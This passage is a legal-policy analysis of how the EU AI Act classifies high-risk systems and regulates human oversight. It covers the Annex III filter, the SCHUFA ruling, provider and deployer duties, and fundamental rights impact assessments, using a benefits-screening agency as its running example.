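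### The eight areas of Annex III

Most of the uses that worry people in hiring and public administration fall under Article 6(2), which refers to the Act's Annex III. The annex covers eight areas, each with a closed list of uses.

| Area | Listed uses include |
|---|---|
| Biometrics | Remote identification, categorisation by sensitive characteristics, emotion recognition |
| Critical infrastructure | Safety components for road traffic, digital infrastructure, and water, gas, heating or electricity supply |
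| Education and vocational training | Admissions, marking, choosing a level of education, detecting cheating |
| Employment | Recruitment and selection, managing people at work |
| Essential private and public services | Eligibility for public benefits, credit scoring, life and health insurance pricing, emergency calls |
| Law enforcement | Polygraphs, reliability of evidence, risk of offending or reoffending |
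| Migration, asylum and border control | Risk assessment of travellers, examination of visa and asylum applications |
| Justice and democratic processes | Assisting judges, influencing elections or referendums |

Operating in one of these areas is not enough to make a system high-risk. In its draft guidelines, the European Commission gives the example of a border gate that compares a traveller's face with their passport photograph. This one-to-one check is not remote identification, but also comparing the face with a criminal database would be. The list includes software that rates an individual's creditworthiness, but not software that rates a company's from its accounts.

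Some classifications depend on whom the user is acting for. An accounting firm that checks for money laundering because the law requires it is acting on its own behalf, so its software is not a law enforcement system. If a public authority delegates its work to a private company, the company's system is classified as though the authority were using it, so a benefits agency could not avoid classification by outsourcing its screening.

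Whether a system counts as high-risk depends largely on how its provider describes the intended purpose, but the European Commission limits how far a provider can rely on exclusions in its terms of service. If a company's terms forbid using its general office assistant for recruitment, but its advertisements show a manager shortlisting candidates with it, the assistant still counts as high-risk. So does a general-purpose system whose provider presents it as suitable for almost anything and does not consistently exclude high-risk uses, particularly where those uses are feasible and foreseeable. If the provider has properly excluded recruitment and an employer uses the assistant for it anyway, the employer changes the system's purpose and can take on the provider's legal duties.

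The European Commission explains in paragraph 70 of the draft that only a system's intended purpose determines whether Annex III covers it. Human involvement "has no effect" on this, since a person who checks a ranking of job applicants does not change what the ranking is for. Article 14 makes human oversight one of the requirements that a high-risk system must meet.

A program that recommends which benefit payments to stop evaluates claimants' eligibility, whoever makes the final decision. Providers' common argument that a tool "only makes recommendations" therefore fails here. Under paragraph 71, human involvement can still matter at the next step, but only as evidence of what task the system performs, so a provider cannot take a system out of the high-risk class simply by requiring a person to be involved.

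### The filter

Article 6(3) exempts some systems whose use Annex III covers. To qualify, a system must meet at least one of four conditions, which the European Commission wants providers to interpret narrowly. The draft gives examples of systems that meet each condition and systems that don't.

| Condition | Could pass | Would fail |
|---|---|---|
| Narrow procedural task | Sorting school applications by the grade applied for | Labelling visa documents "useful" or "less useful" |
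| Improving the result of completed human work | Flagging contradictions in a finished decision | Checking a decision and producing a substantially different one |
| Detecting patterns in past decisions, or departures from them | Analysing officials' completed eligibility checks for quality control | Deriving criteria from past decisions and proposing a new assessment |
| Preparing for an assessment | Finding the legal provisions relevant to a benefits decision | Recommending how to decide a particular claim |

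A system meets the first condition if it handles information without judging it. For example, it may convert scanned visa files into text, put them in fixed folders and mark exact duplicates. It doesn't meet the condition if it ranks the documents by importance, hides some of them or comments on the applicant's credibility, because any of these could affect which evidence an official reads and how seriously they take it.

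Under the second condition, the person must finish the work and reach a result before the system starts. The system may then refine that result but may not alter anybody's rights or legal or economic position. For example, software may pass if it points out that two dates contradict each other in a decision a caseworker has already made. Software that flags a claim for a caseworker to review is not improving completed human work, however thorough the review is.

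The third condition allows software more influence. The software may compare a completed decision with earlier ones and prompt a person to reconsider, for example when a teacher has marked one class unusually harshly. But it may not replace or influence the original assessment without "proper human review". The Commission interprets this as a meaningful and comprehensive review of the system's finding together with the evidence behind the original decision. The system must therefore flag the discrepancy and provide information about it.

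The quality of human review therefore matters directly to the third condition, though the safeguard is weaker than it looks. The provider decides in advance that the system is meant for proper review, but the deployer's staff carry out that review later. Once the system is exempt, the Act's high-risk duties, including those on oversight, no longer apply to the provider or the deployer. The exemption therefore relies on careful review that the high-risk rules do not require, although an authority that finds the reviews superficial could question the classification.

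The fourth condition covers work done before an assessment begins. Providing general background, such as case law or internal guidance, can qualify because it does not evaluate the case at hand, but making a specific recommendation cannot, even if the official is free to reject it.

#### What "materially influence" means

All four conditions are meant to identify systems that do not materially influence a decision. The Act's preamble defines these as systems that have no impact on the substance, and thereby the outcome, of a decision, whether a person or a machine makes it. The test concerns the output's role in the decision, so the official's formal power to disagree does not determine the result.

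Two hypothetical tools for a benefits agency show how the test might apply. One finds the regulation on housing costs and displays it next to the claim. It probably passes, because every official handling such a claim needs the same regulation. The other gives each claimant a fraud score from 0 to 100. It fails, because the score evaluates the case and will affect how suspiciously the official reads the file.

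The third tool summarises the claimant's file. It is harder to classify because a summary contains no score or recommendation, but producing one still involves choosing what to include. If the summary leaves out a letter explaining a missed appointment, the official may decide differently. The Commission objects to sorting documents into useful and less useful ones, which suggests that a tool like this would often not qualify for the exemption. A tool that only shortens each document in turn is more likely to qualify.

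The European Commission also states in paragraph 88 that the filter includes no separate assessment of whether a system poses a significant risk. A provider must meet at least one of the four conditions to claim the exemption, even if it has excellent evidence that its system is harmless. If it meets one, it may claim the exemption even though certain risks remain. The general idea of material influence helps interpret the four conditions but is not an additional condition.

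This can exempt systems that cause harm on a large scale. The Commission accepts that software which detects incomplete forms and returns them to applicants could be performing a narrow procedural task. Suppose an agency receives 100,000 forms a year and the software wrongly returns 1% of them. A thousand people then wait longer for their money. Most of them could be older claimants whose handwriting the software misreads. These errors do not change any official's assessment of a claim, and the four conditions do not take into account how many people are affected or who they are.

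#### Profiling and systems that work together

A system cannot use the filter if it profiles people. Profiling means automated processing of personal data to evaluate someone's work performance, economic situation, reliability, behaviour or other personal aspects. Merely grouping people by age or height is not necessarily profiling, because it may not involve a prediction or judgement about them.

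The exclusion also protects people other than applicants. In one of the Commission's examples, a system looks for departures from a company's usual hiring pattern and evaluates the personal characteristics of the recruiters who conduct the interviews. Looking for departures might have satisfied the third condition, but the system remains high-risk because it profiles the recruiters.

This exclusion makes the rest of the filter irrelevant for typical tools that rank job applicants or score benefit claimants. These tools use personal data to predict something about an individual, such as success in a job or the likelihood of an incorrect claim, so more or better reviewers cannot make them exempt.

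Providers also cannot avoid the rules by dividing a tool into harmless-looking parts. In paragraph 75 of the draft, the European Commission treats several systems as one if their combined purpose or joint outputs materially influence an individual decision. This includes AI agents, which carry out linked tasks with some independence. For example, one agent might collect a claimant's records, another compare them with tax data and a third draft a recommendation. The first agent might be exempt on its own, but not as part of this arrangement. A component can still be exempt if it is genuinely separable and does not structure or supply material that influences the decision.

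#### Who checks the exemption

Providers apply the filter themselves. They must document their reasoning before putting the system on the market and register it in an EU database. The European Commission wants the documentation to describe the intended purpose, explain why Annex III covers the use, identify the condition that applies and show that the system does not profile people. It does not ask for an estimate of how many people the system will affect or how much an error would harm them.

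Authorities can request the document, reclassify the system, require corrections, and fine a provider that misclassified it to avoid the rules. In 2026, the European Union reduced the information that providers must register about exempt systems but kept the registration requirement, citing market surveillance and public accountability. The database could help researchers notice that many agencies have bought similar exempt tools, but it would not by itself show how those tools had affected claimants.

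### The SCHUFA judgment

EU data protection law gives human involvement a larger role than the AI Act does. The right against automated decisions in Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) covers only those based *solely* on automated processing, so an organisation may want to argue that a person made the decision. The Court of Justice limited this argument on 7 December 2023 in the SCHUFA case, C-634/21.

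SCHUFA is a German credit agency that calculates how likely people are to repay their debts. A lender refused a loan to a woman, identified as OQ in the judgment, after receiving negative information from SCHUFA. She asked the agency what data it held and how it had used them. SCHUFA told her the score and outlined its method, but would not disclose the factors it had considered or their weights. It argued that it only supplied information and that its customers made the decisions.

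The Court held that calculating the score could itself be an automated decision if a third party "draws strongly" on it to enter into, carry out or end a contract with the person. According to the German court that referred the case, a low score almost always led a bank to refuse a loan. Treating the score as mere preparation would have left a gap in protection. The bank might be unable to explain a score it had not calculated, and the agency that could explain it would not have to, because it had not formally made the decision.

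The SCHUFA judgment and the AI Act's filter both turn on how much the machine's output influences a decision, rather than on who signs it, but they apply at different times and require different evidence. The SCHUFA test concerns how the recipient uses a score, so records of loans that banks granted despite low scores would be useful evidence, although a low override rate can also mean that the scores are usually right. The AI Act classifies a system by its intended purpose before it is in use, so the provider of a listed credit-scoring system cannot leave the high-risk class by showing that banks often disagree with its scores.

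The thresholds also differ. Suppose a bank employee spends an hour on each application and treats the score as one consideration among ten. The score may not be an automated decision under Article 22 of the GDPR, because the employee doesn't draw strongly on it, but the scoring system is still high-risk under the AI Act. If the employee follows the score almost every time, both laws are likely to apply.

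Genuine human involvement can therefore take a decision outside Article 22, whereas the AI Act keeps the system in the high-risk class and regulates how people oversee it. The Court set no measure for "draws strongly", so national courts must judge how much independent thought is enough. The AI Act avoids that dispute for listed uses, but a similar one arises when applying the filter, because providers must decide what counts as preparation.

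### How the Commission can change the list

The weighing of harms and safeguards that is missing from the classification of a single system takes place when the Commission amends Annex III. Under Article 7(1), it can add a use within one of the eight existing areas if the risk to health, safety or fundamental rights is at least as great as the risk from uses already on the list. Article 7(2) sets out what it must consider. The criteria include:

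- how autonomously the system acts, and whether a person can override a decision or recommendation that may cause harm
- how widely people use the system, and what harm or serious concern it has already caused
- how severe the harm could be, and whether it could affect many people or fall disproportionately on one group
- how far people depend on the outcome because they cannot reasonably opt out
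- whether there is an imbalance of power between them and the deployer
- how easily someone can correct or reverse the outcome

The Commission must also consider the type of data involved, the system's benefits, and whether existing law already prevents the harm or offers redress.

Software that private landlords use to rank prospective tenants by their likely behaviour could be a candidate for addition to Annex III. The annex does not list tenant ranking itself, although it would cover any credit scoring involved. The Commission would first have to treat rented housing as an essential private service, which would place the use within an existing area. Landlords can ignore the ranking, which counts against adding the use. But many tenants have little choice of landlord, those with low scores might face the same software at every agency in the city, and by the time someone corrects a mistake,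 the landlord has let the flat to someone else.

When deciding whether to list this use, the Commission can compare the protection that landlords' discretion offers with the harms it does not prevent. Once the use is on the list, a provider cannot repeat that comparison for its own product and claim that the landlords who use it are unusually careful.

Article 7(2) has two weaknesses as a joint test of oversight and social harm. First, it refers to the *possibility* of a human override, which may exist on paper even where reviewers lack the time or knowledge to use it. Second, it requires the Commission to consider a system's benefits for "society at large", but only its harms to health, safety and fundamental rights. The criteria include large numbers of affected people and unequal effects on a group, so they cover much of what Smuha calls collective harm. However, damage to public debate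 or the rule of law counts only as a harm to fundamental rights. The Commission leaves some room for this in the draft, which describes the Act as protecting fundamental rights "including democracy and the rule of law".

The Commission reviews the list every year. It can remove a use that no longer poses a significant risk, provided the overall level of protection does not fall. It can also amend the filter's conditions, but adding a whole new area requires new legislation.

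### Whether the design is justified

There is good reason to ignore human reviewers when classifying a system, because if adequate oversight took a system out of the high-risk class, it would also remove the legal requirement to provide that oversight. A provider could gain the exemption by promising careful review, and the deployer could then cut the reviewers' time without breaching the high-risk rules. The third filter condition already carries this risk on a small scale, and extending that condition to every listed use would make the risk far more serious.

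Providers also classify their products before sale, when they may not know whether a customer's staff will have ten minutes or thirty seconds to review each application. A rule based on purpose gives the same product the same classification throughout the EU. It also prevents providers from avoiding a classification through nominal review, because an "approve" button is easy to add but does not change the product's purpose.

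The drawback is that some providers have to comply with rules their systems may not need. A company might prove through testing that its recruitment tool makes few mistakes and that reviewers catch nearly all of them, and still have the same duties as a careless competitor. The test results would help it meet those duties but would not exempt it from them. This seems reasonable where the people affected have little power to protect themselves, especially since showing that oversight works would require evidence from every workplace that buys the tool.

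The stronger criticism is that the list misses some harms. Smuha objected in 2021 that the Commission's proposal assessed systems in isolation and neglected their cumulative effects. The draft guidelines answer only a small part of this objection, because paragraph 75 combines the components of one arrangement but not the separate systems of ten agencies or a hundred employers. Recommender systems such as the news app or the video service with its dieting clips have no listed purpose. Annex III covers systems intended to influence elections, but not a system that influences them as a side effect of maximising the time people spend using it.

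Defenders of a closed list can reply that other laws deal with some of these cases, as the Digital Services Act does for the largest platforms, and that "harm to society" is too vague for a company to apply to its own product. A provider told to classify any system that might weaken public debate could not be sure whether a spelling checker was safe to sell. The Commission can at least respond to new risks through the annual review, though it can add uses only within the existing areas.

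The argument for ignoring reviewers is separate from the argument for a closed list, so lawmakers could keep the rule that human review never exempts a listed use and still change the filter to account for scale and unequal effects. The software that wrongly returns a thousand benefit forms would then need closer scrutiny, even though it never judges a claim. The provider may not know how many forms each agency handles or who fills them in. The agency does know, but the Act gives it no role in deciding whether the provider may use the filter.

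## What the AI Act requires once a use is high-risk

When a benefits agency buys high-risk screening software, the AI Act places duties on both the supplier, as provider, and the agency, as deployer. Four articles link human oversight to the prevention of harm. Article 9 requires the provider to find and reduce the system's risks. Article 14 requires a design that lets people deal with the risks that remain, and Article 26 requires the deployer to appoint people who are able to do this. Article 27 also requires some deployers to assess in advance whom the system could harm. These articles protect health, safety and fundamental rights, so they cover harm to society only when it is also harm to one of these.

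### Reducing risk before sale

The provider must manage a system's risks throughout its lifecycle. The European Commission's *Article 9* page divides this work into four steps. The provider identifies the known and reasonably foreseeable risks of the intended use. It estimates the seriousness of these risks and of those from foreseeable misuse. Once customers are using the system, the provider evaluates further risks that appear in the operating data. It also adopts measures against the risks it has identified.

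These measures have an order of priority. Suppose benefits-screening software mistakes seasonal wages for undeclared income. The supplier must first try to remove the fault through design, as far as technically feasible, perhaps by having the software consider a full year of earnings. If some errors remain, the supplier may need to add a control, such as giving no score to people with irregular wages. It must also tell the agency about the weakness and, where appropriate, offer training, so that caseworkers know which flags to doubt.

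Before the sale, the provider has to test the software against metrics and probabilistic thresholds it has defined in advance. It might decide, for example, that the software may wrongly flag at most 2% of seasonal workers. Article 9 sets no figure and requires only that the remaining risk "is judged to be acceptable", both for each hazard and for the system as a whole. For most uses in Annex III, including benefit screening and recruitment, providers carry out the conformity assessment themselves, so no outside body has to agree with this judgement before the sale.

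Article 9 covers only risks that the provider can reasonably reduce through design, development or technical information. This is fair to a provider whose customer later dismisses half its caseworkers, but it also leaves some social harms that nobody has to manage. A provider whose product flags the same group too often in ten agencies can correct the design, so it has to address the problem. But if ten agencies use ten different products and claimants come to see the whole benefits system as hostile, no provider can fix that by changing its own software.

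Many of the Act's requirements for high-risk systems concern management and paperwork. *From Legal Text to AI-specific Risk Sources* (Schnitzer, Auer and colleagues, 2026) splits Articles 9 to 15 into 87 separate requirements. Four raters with backgrounds in AI engineering and research sorted them into those that address a source of risk specific to AI, those that prescribe a process, and those that call for documentation. Only a minority directly address a source of risk. The count doesn't measure importance, because one duty to test a system may prevent more harm than ten duties to describe it, and records can reveal a pattern that nobody noticed at the time. But it suggests that a provider could do much of its compliance work without changing how its system behaves.

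### Five abilities for an overseer

The European Commission's *Article 14* page gives the Act's clearest link between human oversight and societal well-being. Oversight must aim to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety or fundamental rights, particularly those that persist despite the other requirements. In the benefits example, the caseworkers are there to catch the errors about seasonal workers that the supplier could not eliminate. The agency's reviewers therefore need to look for the remaining risks that the supplier lists.

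The oversight measures must suit the system's risks, its level of autonomy and the context of its use. Software that suspends payments by itself needs a faster means of intervention than software that recommends which claims to check. The provider can build the measures into the system, specify measures for the deployer to apply, or do both. It must supply the system in a way that enables overseers, as far as is appropriate and proportionate, to:

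- understand what the system can and cannot do, and monitor its operation for anomalies, malfunctions and unexpected performance
- remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on an automated system's output
- interpret the output correctly
- decide not to use the system in a particular situation, or disregard, override or reverse its output
- intervene in its operation, or bring it to a safe halt with a stop button or similar procedure

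Most of these abilities correspond to the conditions for effective oversight that Sterz and colleagues described. Understanding the system and interpreting its output give overseers the knowledge they need, and being able to override or stop it gives them causal power. Awareness of automation bias may help them keep control of their judgement, though a tired reviewer can know about the bias and still give in to it. Article 14 does not require good intentions, so a prejudiced caseworker could have all five abilities.

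The list in Article 14 best suits a human in the loop. Monitoring could also cover the patterns across many cases that a human on the loop needs to see, but only if the overseer has figures for each group. An overseer can stop the system in an emergency, but that doesn't put a human in command, because Article 14 doesn't require anyone to consider whether the agency should have bought the system.

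For remote biometric identification, such as matching faces in a station against a watch list, Article 14 also bars the deployer from acting on a match until at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately confirmed it. If each of them would accept one false match in five and their mistakes are independent, both will accept the same false match once in 25 (0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04). If the same blurred image misleads both, the rate could be close to one in five, so the protection depends on how independent the two checks are.

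The rule does not apply in law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum where EU or national law considers it disproportionate. In these areas, a false match can lead to an arrest or a refusal at the border. Even where the rule applies, it prevents only misidentification. It does not help when people stay away from a demonstration because of the cameras, since the two officers then have no match to check.

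### The deployer's overseers

The provider can make oversight possible, but the deployer decides who does it. *Exploring Article 14 of the EU AI Proposal* (2022), which examined the Commission's original text in the context of public services, criticised it for placing little emphasis on the overseers' responsibilities. The final Act addresses part of this criticism. According to the European Commission's *Article 26* page, deployers must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

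This is stricter than the general duty on AI literacy, which no longer requires any particular level of understanding. But the Act does not define "support" or specify how long a review should take, and it leaves deployers free to organise their own resources. If an agency allowed four minutes for each file, an authority could argue that the agency's caseworkers lacked the necessary support, but it could not cite a minimum review time in the Act.

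Deployers must also monitor the system. If they have reason to think that using it as instructed may endanger health, safety or fundamental rights, they must suspend its use and inform the provider or distributor and the market surveillance authority, the national body that enforces the Act. This duty comes closer to having a human in command, because deployers may have to stop using a system even when it works as its supplier intended. However, an agency is unlikely to detect such a risk unless it looks at results across many claims.

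Two rules affect whether an agency can check its system for unequal treatment. Deployers must keep the automatic logs they control for at least six months. An agency that screens claims twice a year and keeps only the minimum might never have enough logs to compare one round with the next. To compare groups, it may also need sensitive data such as ethnicity or disability, which EU data protection law restricts. A 2026 EU amendment allows deployers of high-risk systems to process such data where this is strictly necessary to detect and correct bias. They may do so only if anonymous or synthetic data are inadequate, and they must not pass the sensitive data on and must delete them afterwards. The amendment permits the agency to look for unequal treatment but expressly does not require it.

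Finally, deployers of Annex III systems that make or assist with decisions about people must tell those people that they are subject to the system. This partly addresses what Smuha calls the knowledge gap problem, because a claimant at least learns that software was involved. But a claimant who suspects that the software singles out people like them would still need figures that the notice does not have to include.

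### The fundamental rights impact assessment

The assessment required by Article 27 covers affected groups, risks of harm and oversight measures in one document. The legal scholar Gill-Pedro describes the duty to carry it out as one of the most contentious parts of the negotiations on the Act. The Commission's 2021 proposal did not include this duty.

According to the European Commission's *Article 27* page, the duty to assess a system's effects on people's rights applies to public bodies, private organisations that provide public services, and anyone who uses a high-risk system for credit scoring or for pricing life and health insurance. It covers the uses listed in Annex III, except those in critical infrastructure, and does not cover AI that is high-risk only because it is part of a regulated product. A public hospital that ranks job applicants must therefore assess the effects on their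 rights, while a private company that uses the same software does not have to, even though its applicants have as much to lose. The European Parliament's 2023 proposal would have covered both employers.

The deployer must make the assessment before first using the system and update it when circumstances change. In similar cases, it may rely on an earlier assessment or on one the provider has carried out. The deployer must normally notify the market surveillance authority of the results, using a questionnaire from the AI Office, the Commission department that helps to enforce the Act. In November 2025, the Commission was still preparing guidelines with a template, according to a document published by the Council of the European Union. *The Fundamental Rights Impact Assessment (FRIA) in the AI Act* (Mantelero, 2024) had already proposed the main elements of such a template.

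Many deployers must also assess the risks of processing personal data under EU data protection law. The AI Act originally required its own impact assessment to complement the data protection assessment. Since the 2026 amendment, deployers may refer to the relevant parts of the data protection assessment or copy them. EDRi's *AI Omnibus analysis* (2026), by a network of digital rights organisations, welcomes the decision to keep the impact assessment but warns that cross-references could narrow it to data protection risks. The law requires a data protection assessment to consider risks to all of people's rights and freedoms, so a good one could supply much of the material. But a weak one might cover passwords and storage periods in detail and omit the risk that a claimant could lose their home.

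Enforcement is also weaker than for the deployer's other duties. The Act sets a maximum fine of €15 million, or 3% of a company's worldwide turnover if that is higher, for breaches of Article 26. Article 27 is not on the list of provisions that carry this fine, so national law generally sets the penalty for breaching it. Each member state also decides to what extent its public authorities can be fined. An equality body that wants to read an agency's assessment must now request it through the market surveillance authority, though it keeps any power it has under other laws to ask the agency directly.

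### A worked assessment for a benefits screener

Suppose the agency with 100,000 claimants plans to start using its screening software in March 2028, after the high-risk requirements begin to apply. It might complete the six elements of Article 27 as follows.

| Element | The agency's entry |
|---|---|
| Processes in which it will use the system | The software scores every current claim. Caseworkers read the flagged files and decide whether to stop a payment |
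| Period and frequency of use | Twice a year for three years |
| People and groups likely to be affected | Claimants and their households, particularly seasonal workers, disabled people and people with foreign documents |
| Specific risks of harm to them | Rent arrears after a wrongly stopped payment; more frequent investigation of some groups; intrusion into family life |
| How it will implement human oversight | Trained caseworkers can reject any flag. A supervisor compares the groups after each round and can suspend screening |
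| What it will do if the risks materialise | Restore payments within five working days, repay arrears, handle complaints through a separate office and report serious problems to the head of the agency |

An agency less careful than this one could mention only the caseworkers under human oversight and still have an entry for every element. Its fourth entry would list unequal investigation of groups as a risk, and its fifth would describe caseworkers who see 50 files each and cannot detect that inequality. Article 27 requires the deployer to describe the risks and the oversight, but not to explain which overseer would notice which risk.

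The assessment covers individual and collective harm fairly well because it has to identify groups as well as individual people, but it covers harm to society unevenly.

| Possible harm | Does it belong in the assessment? |
|---|---|
| A claimant cannot pay the rent | Yes |
| The software subjects one group to more investigations | Yes, if the agency identifies the group |
| Eligible people stop claiming because they fear investigation | Only if the agency counts people outside the system as affected |
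| Officials gradually lose the ability to judge claims without the software | Only through its effects on claimants |
| The public loses confidence that the agency applies the law fairly | Not as a separate harm |
| Several agencies' systems exclude the same people | No, because each agency describes its own use |
| Training and running the software consumes energy | No, unless it creates a specific risk for an affected group |

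This is because the fourth element covers risks of harm to the people and groups identified under the third, so the agency must be able to identify who would be harmed. One could read "fundamental rights" more broadly, because the Act's statement of purpose ties them to democracy and the rule of law. On this reading, an agency should consider whether its officials can still give lawful reasons for their decisions. But it would still have to describe the problem as a risk to particular people, such as claimants who receive no proper explanation.

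Article 27 also doesn't require the agency to compare the software with other ways of finding errors, or to abandon it if the risks are too great. The sixth element covers measures for when harm occurs rather than measures to prevent it. Under Parliament's stricter 2023 version, a deployer would have had to consider effects on the environment and could not have used the system without a detailed plan for reducing harm to fundamental rights.

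Member states may still be able to give the assessment more force. Gill-Pedro argues that they can use it to secure fundamental rights, and that providers could not challenge the resulting decisions under the EU's internal market rules. The notifications could also help authorities find problems that several agencies share. If ten agencies all expected problems for seasonal workers, an authority that received their assessments could notice the pattern, which no single agency would know about. But if nine of them simply relied on the first one's assessment, they would repeat whatever it had missed.

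### What became of societal well-being

The European Parliament's negotiating position, adopted in June 2023, came closer to giving societal well-being its own article. Parliament proposed six general principles for all AI systems, including human agency and oversight and "social and environmental well-being". The six matched the expert group's seven requirements, leaving out only accountability. Companies and public bodies would have had to make their best efforts to follow the principles.

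Parliament's proposed principles would have given an assessor a legal basis for raising effects on society, but no test to apply to them. For high-risk systems, Parliament regarded the detailed requirements as the way to comply with the principles, and those requirements included an article on human oversight but none on society. For other systems, the text specified that the principles created no new obligations.

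The final Act moved the principles to Recital 27 of its preamble, which describes them as non-binding. The recital kept Parliament's explanation of well-being almost unchanged. Under the recital, AI systems should benefit all human beings, and people should monitor and assess the systems' long-term effects "on the individual, society and democracy" (artificialintelligenceact.eu). Recital 6 also describes increasing human well-being as the ultimate aim of AI (Mishcon de Reya, *Recital 6*). A court can use a recital to interpret an article, but a recital cannot create a duty that no article contains.

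Recital 27 has one practical use, as a basis for voluntary codes of conduct. SpringLex links it to Article 95, under which the AI Office and member states must encourage such codes. A code can apply elements of the 2019 guidelines to any AI system, with clear objectives and indicators to measure progress. For example, benefits agencies could agree to track how many eligible people stop claiming after screening begins. This would give societal well-being a measurable test, which the guidelines lacked, although an agency that expected a bad result could decline to join.

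Binding rules do cover harm to society when it counts as a systemic risk from the most capable general-purpose models. The adopted text, the Council of the European Union's *Artificial Intelligence Act* (2024), presumes that a model falls in this class if its training took more than 10²⁵ computing operations. The provider must test the model, including through simulated attacks; assess and reduce systemic risks at EU level; report serious incidents; and protect the model from theft. The preamble's examples of such risks include disruption of critical sectors, harm to democratic processes and the spread of false or discriminatory content.

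These duties apply whatever customers use the model for. The model's provider has to assess risks to society, though it may know nothing about a particular benefits office. The office, which knows its claimants, has to assess only the risks to them. If the office's screener runs on one of the largest models, both assessments will exist, but no article requires anyone to combine them. If it runs on a small model made for the purpose, nobody has to assess systemic risk, even though the screener may affect just as many claimants.

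### Legal criticism of Article 14

Critics of Article 14 mostly accept its aim but doubt that the rules will achieve it. *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, by the legal scholars Johann Laux and Hannah Ruschemeier, focuses on the duty about automation bias. The provider must enable overseers to remain *aware* of the bias, which is different from preventing it. An on-screen warning might satisfy the duty even if caseworkers routinely click past it.

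Laux and Ruschemeier also question whether the duty falls on the right party. Automation bias depends partly on the software's design, which the provider controls, and partly on conditions such as workload, which the deployer controls. Enforcement is difficult too, because a reviewer who approves a wrong flag may have trusted the software too much or may have made the same mistake independently. Laux and Ruschemeier want the harmonised standards to refer to current research on how people work with AI.

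In defence of the Act, lawmakers can hardly order people to be unbiased, and research on automation bias will change faster than legislation. The deployer's duty to provide competent and supported overseers also covers some of the working conditions that Article 14 leaves out. But this defence depends on later guidance supplying the detail. Spain's AI supervisory agency, AESIA, has written more than 30 pages of guidance on applying Article 14, but the only harmonised standard so far covers the provider's quality management.

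In *Institutionalised Distrust and Human Oversight of Artificial Intelligence* (2023), published before lawmakers agreed on the AI Act's final text, Laux argued that human overseers may lack competence or have harmful incentives, and that the draft gave little guidance on making their work effective. Better training would not meet this broader objection. Democracies face a similar problem with officeholders, so they design institutions on the assumption that people in power will sometimes fail. For example, they limit terms, make decisions collectively, require officials to give reasons and let courts review decisions. Laux proposed applying the same principles to people who oversee AI.

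A benefits agency could check its reviewers by rotating them, requiring written reasons for stopping a payment, and having a panel decide the most serious cases. Article 14's two-person rule already requires a collective decision, but only for remote biometric identification. Having two people read each of 5,000 files would double the work or halve the time for each reading. Extra reviewers may also feel less responsible because they expect a colleague to catch the error. These checks work better against a careless or prejudiced reviewer than against a pattern that appears only across thousands of files. To catch such a pattern, the agency would have to let outsiders examine its overall results.

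Another difficulty is establishing whether overseers can override the system in practice. Bauer (2026), in *Doctrine as a Fixed Point*, argues that Article 14 requires overseers to have this ability rather than simply to be present, and that a regulator can verify it no better than a customer can. An inspector can confirm from an attendance list that caseworkers took a course, but not that they would recognise a wrong flag. Bauer also thinks the ability declines when the system works well, which is plausible because reviewers who rarely see errors get little practice in finding them.

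Bauer's article, mainly a mathematical model of liability, considers whether contracts could provide the missing evidence. A supplier that maintains real human backup could promise to pay its customer if a service fails, while one with only nominal reviewers could not afford the promise. The payment has to exceed the customer's loss because the customer cannot prove every failure. If a failure costs €10,000 and the customer can prove it half the time, the supplier must promise €20,000 for the customer to recover the full loss on average. Courts would therefore undermine the arrangement if they capped the payment at the actual loss.

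The model's conclusions depend on its assumptions, and Bauer, who runs a compliance consultancy, states that no known court has yet accepted the legal interest it relies on. Such a contract would also compensate the customer rather than the people affected. A benefits agency could recover its costs after a failure while its claimants received nothing.

An overseer's ability is also easier to check than Bauer suggests. An agency could place 100 files it knows are wrongly flagged among its caseworkers' ordinary work and count how many they correct. If they corrected 60, their estimated success rate would be 60%, give or take about ten percentage points. Caseworkers who suspected a test might be more careful than usual, so the true rate could be lower. The agency could test its supervisor as well, by preparing figures in which the software flags one group far more often than another and seeing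 whether the supervisor suspends the screening. The Act requires neither test, but the agency could include both results under the human oversight element of its impact assessment.

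## How other assessment schemes combine the two

In a checklist on human intervention in automated decisions, the EU's data protection supervisor (EDPS, 2026) recommends that human oversight be proportionate to the risk a system poses to individuals and society. It recommends formal, fail-safe processes where the risk is high and lighter ones where it is low. Article 27 of the AI Act does not require oversight to depend on the harm a system could do.

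Several governments and standards bodies run assessment schemes that could put this advice into practice. They differ in whether a finding of serious social harm obliges anyone to add oversight. In Canada it can, through a points score. US federal agencies and South Korean companies must provide oversight if a use falls into a category set by law. The other schemes leave that decision to the assessor's judgement.

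### The expert group's checklist

*The Assessment List for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence (ALTAI)*, a 2020 checklist by the High-Level Expert Group on AI, turns the seven requirements of the group's 2019 guidelines into questions. The group wants a mixed team to answer them, including developers, lawyers, managers and the front-line staff who will work with the system. The team should carry out a fundamental rights impact assessment before answering the questions.

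The questions on human agency concern the system's influence on people. Could users mistake its output for a person's decision, or rely on it too much? Could it encourage attachment or addiction, or manipulate what people do? Five questions then deal with human oversight:

- Is the system self-learning or autonomous, and is a human in the loop, on the loop or in command?
- Have the overseers had specific training?
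- Can the organisation detect and respond to adverse effects on users and on the people the system's decisions affect?
- Is there a stop button or a procedure for safely aborting an operation?
- Are there special controls for a self-learning or autonomous system?

The questions on societal and environmental well-being come twelve pages later. They cover energy use and carbon emissions, then effects on jobs, including whether the organisation consulted workers and whether staff might lose skills. The last questions are about whether the system could harm society at large or democracy. If it could, the team should say whether it has considered effects beyond users and the people directly affected, and what it has done to reduce the harm.

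A benefits agency could answer every question on the list honestly and still learn little about whether its oversight works. It might report that trained caseworkers read every flagged file, and later that eligible people may stop claiming because they fear investigation. Both answers would be correct, but caseworkers who see only flagged files won't see the cases of people who stopped claiming. The list has no points or thresholds, and no rule that one answer changes what another must contain.

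The High-Level Expert Group on AI asks organisations to document conflicts between requirements and explain their trade-offs. This would help an agency whose oversight slows payments, for example. But the caseworkers' review has no effect on the well-being of people who stop claiming. Since this is not a conflict, documenting conflicts would not reveal the problem.

The two sets of questions overlap in one place. Over-reliance on the system appears under human agency and loss of skills under well-being, but they are closely related because caseworkers who no longer assess claims themselves will become worse at spotting a wrong flag. A team that read the two answers together could conclude that the agency's oversight will weaken over time, but the team decides whether to do so.

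This looseness was partly deliberate, because the group meant organisations to pick the questions that suit their system and add others. It does not guarantee that a system assessed this way meets the requirements. A small company can use such a list without a lawyer, and a conscientious team may well think of harms it would otherwise have missed, but there are no consequences for careless answers.

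### Canada's scoring system

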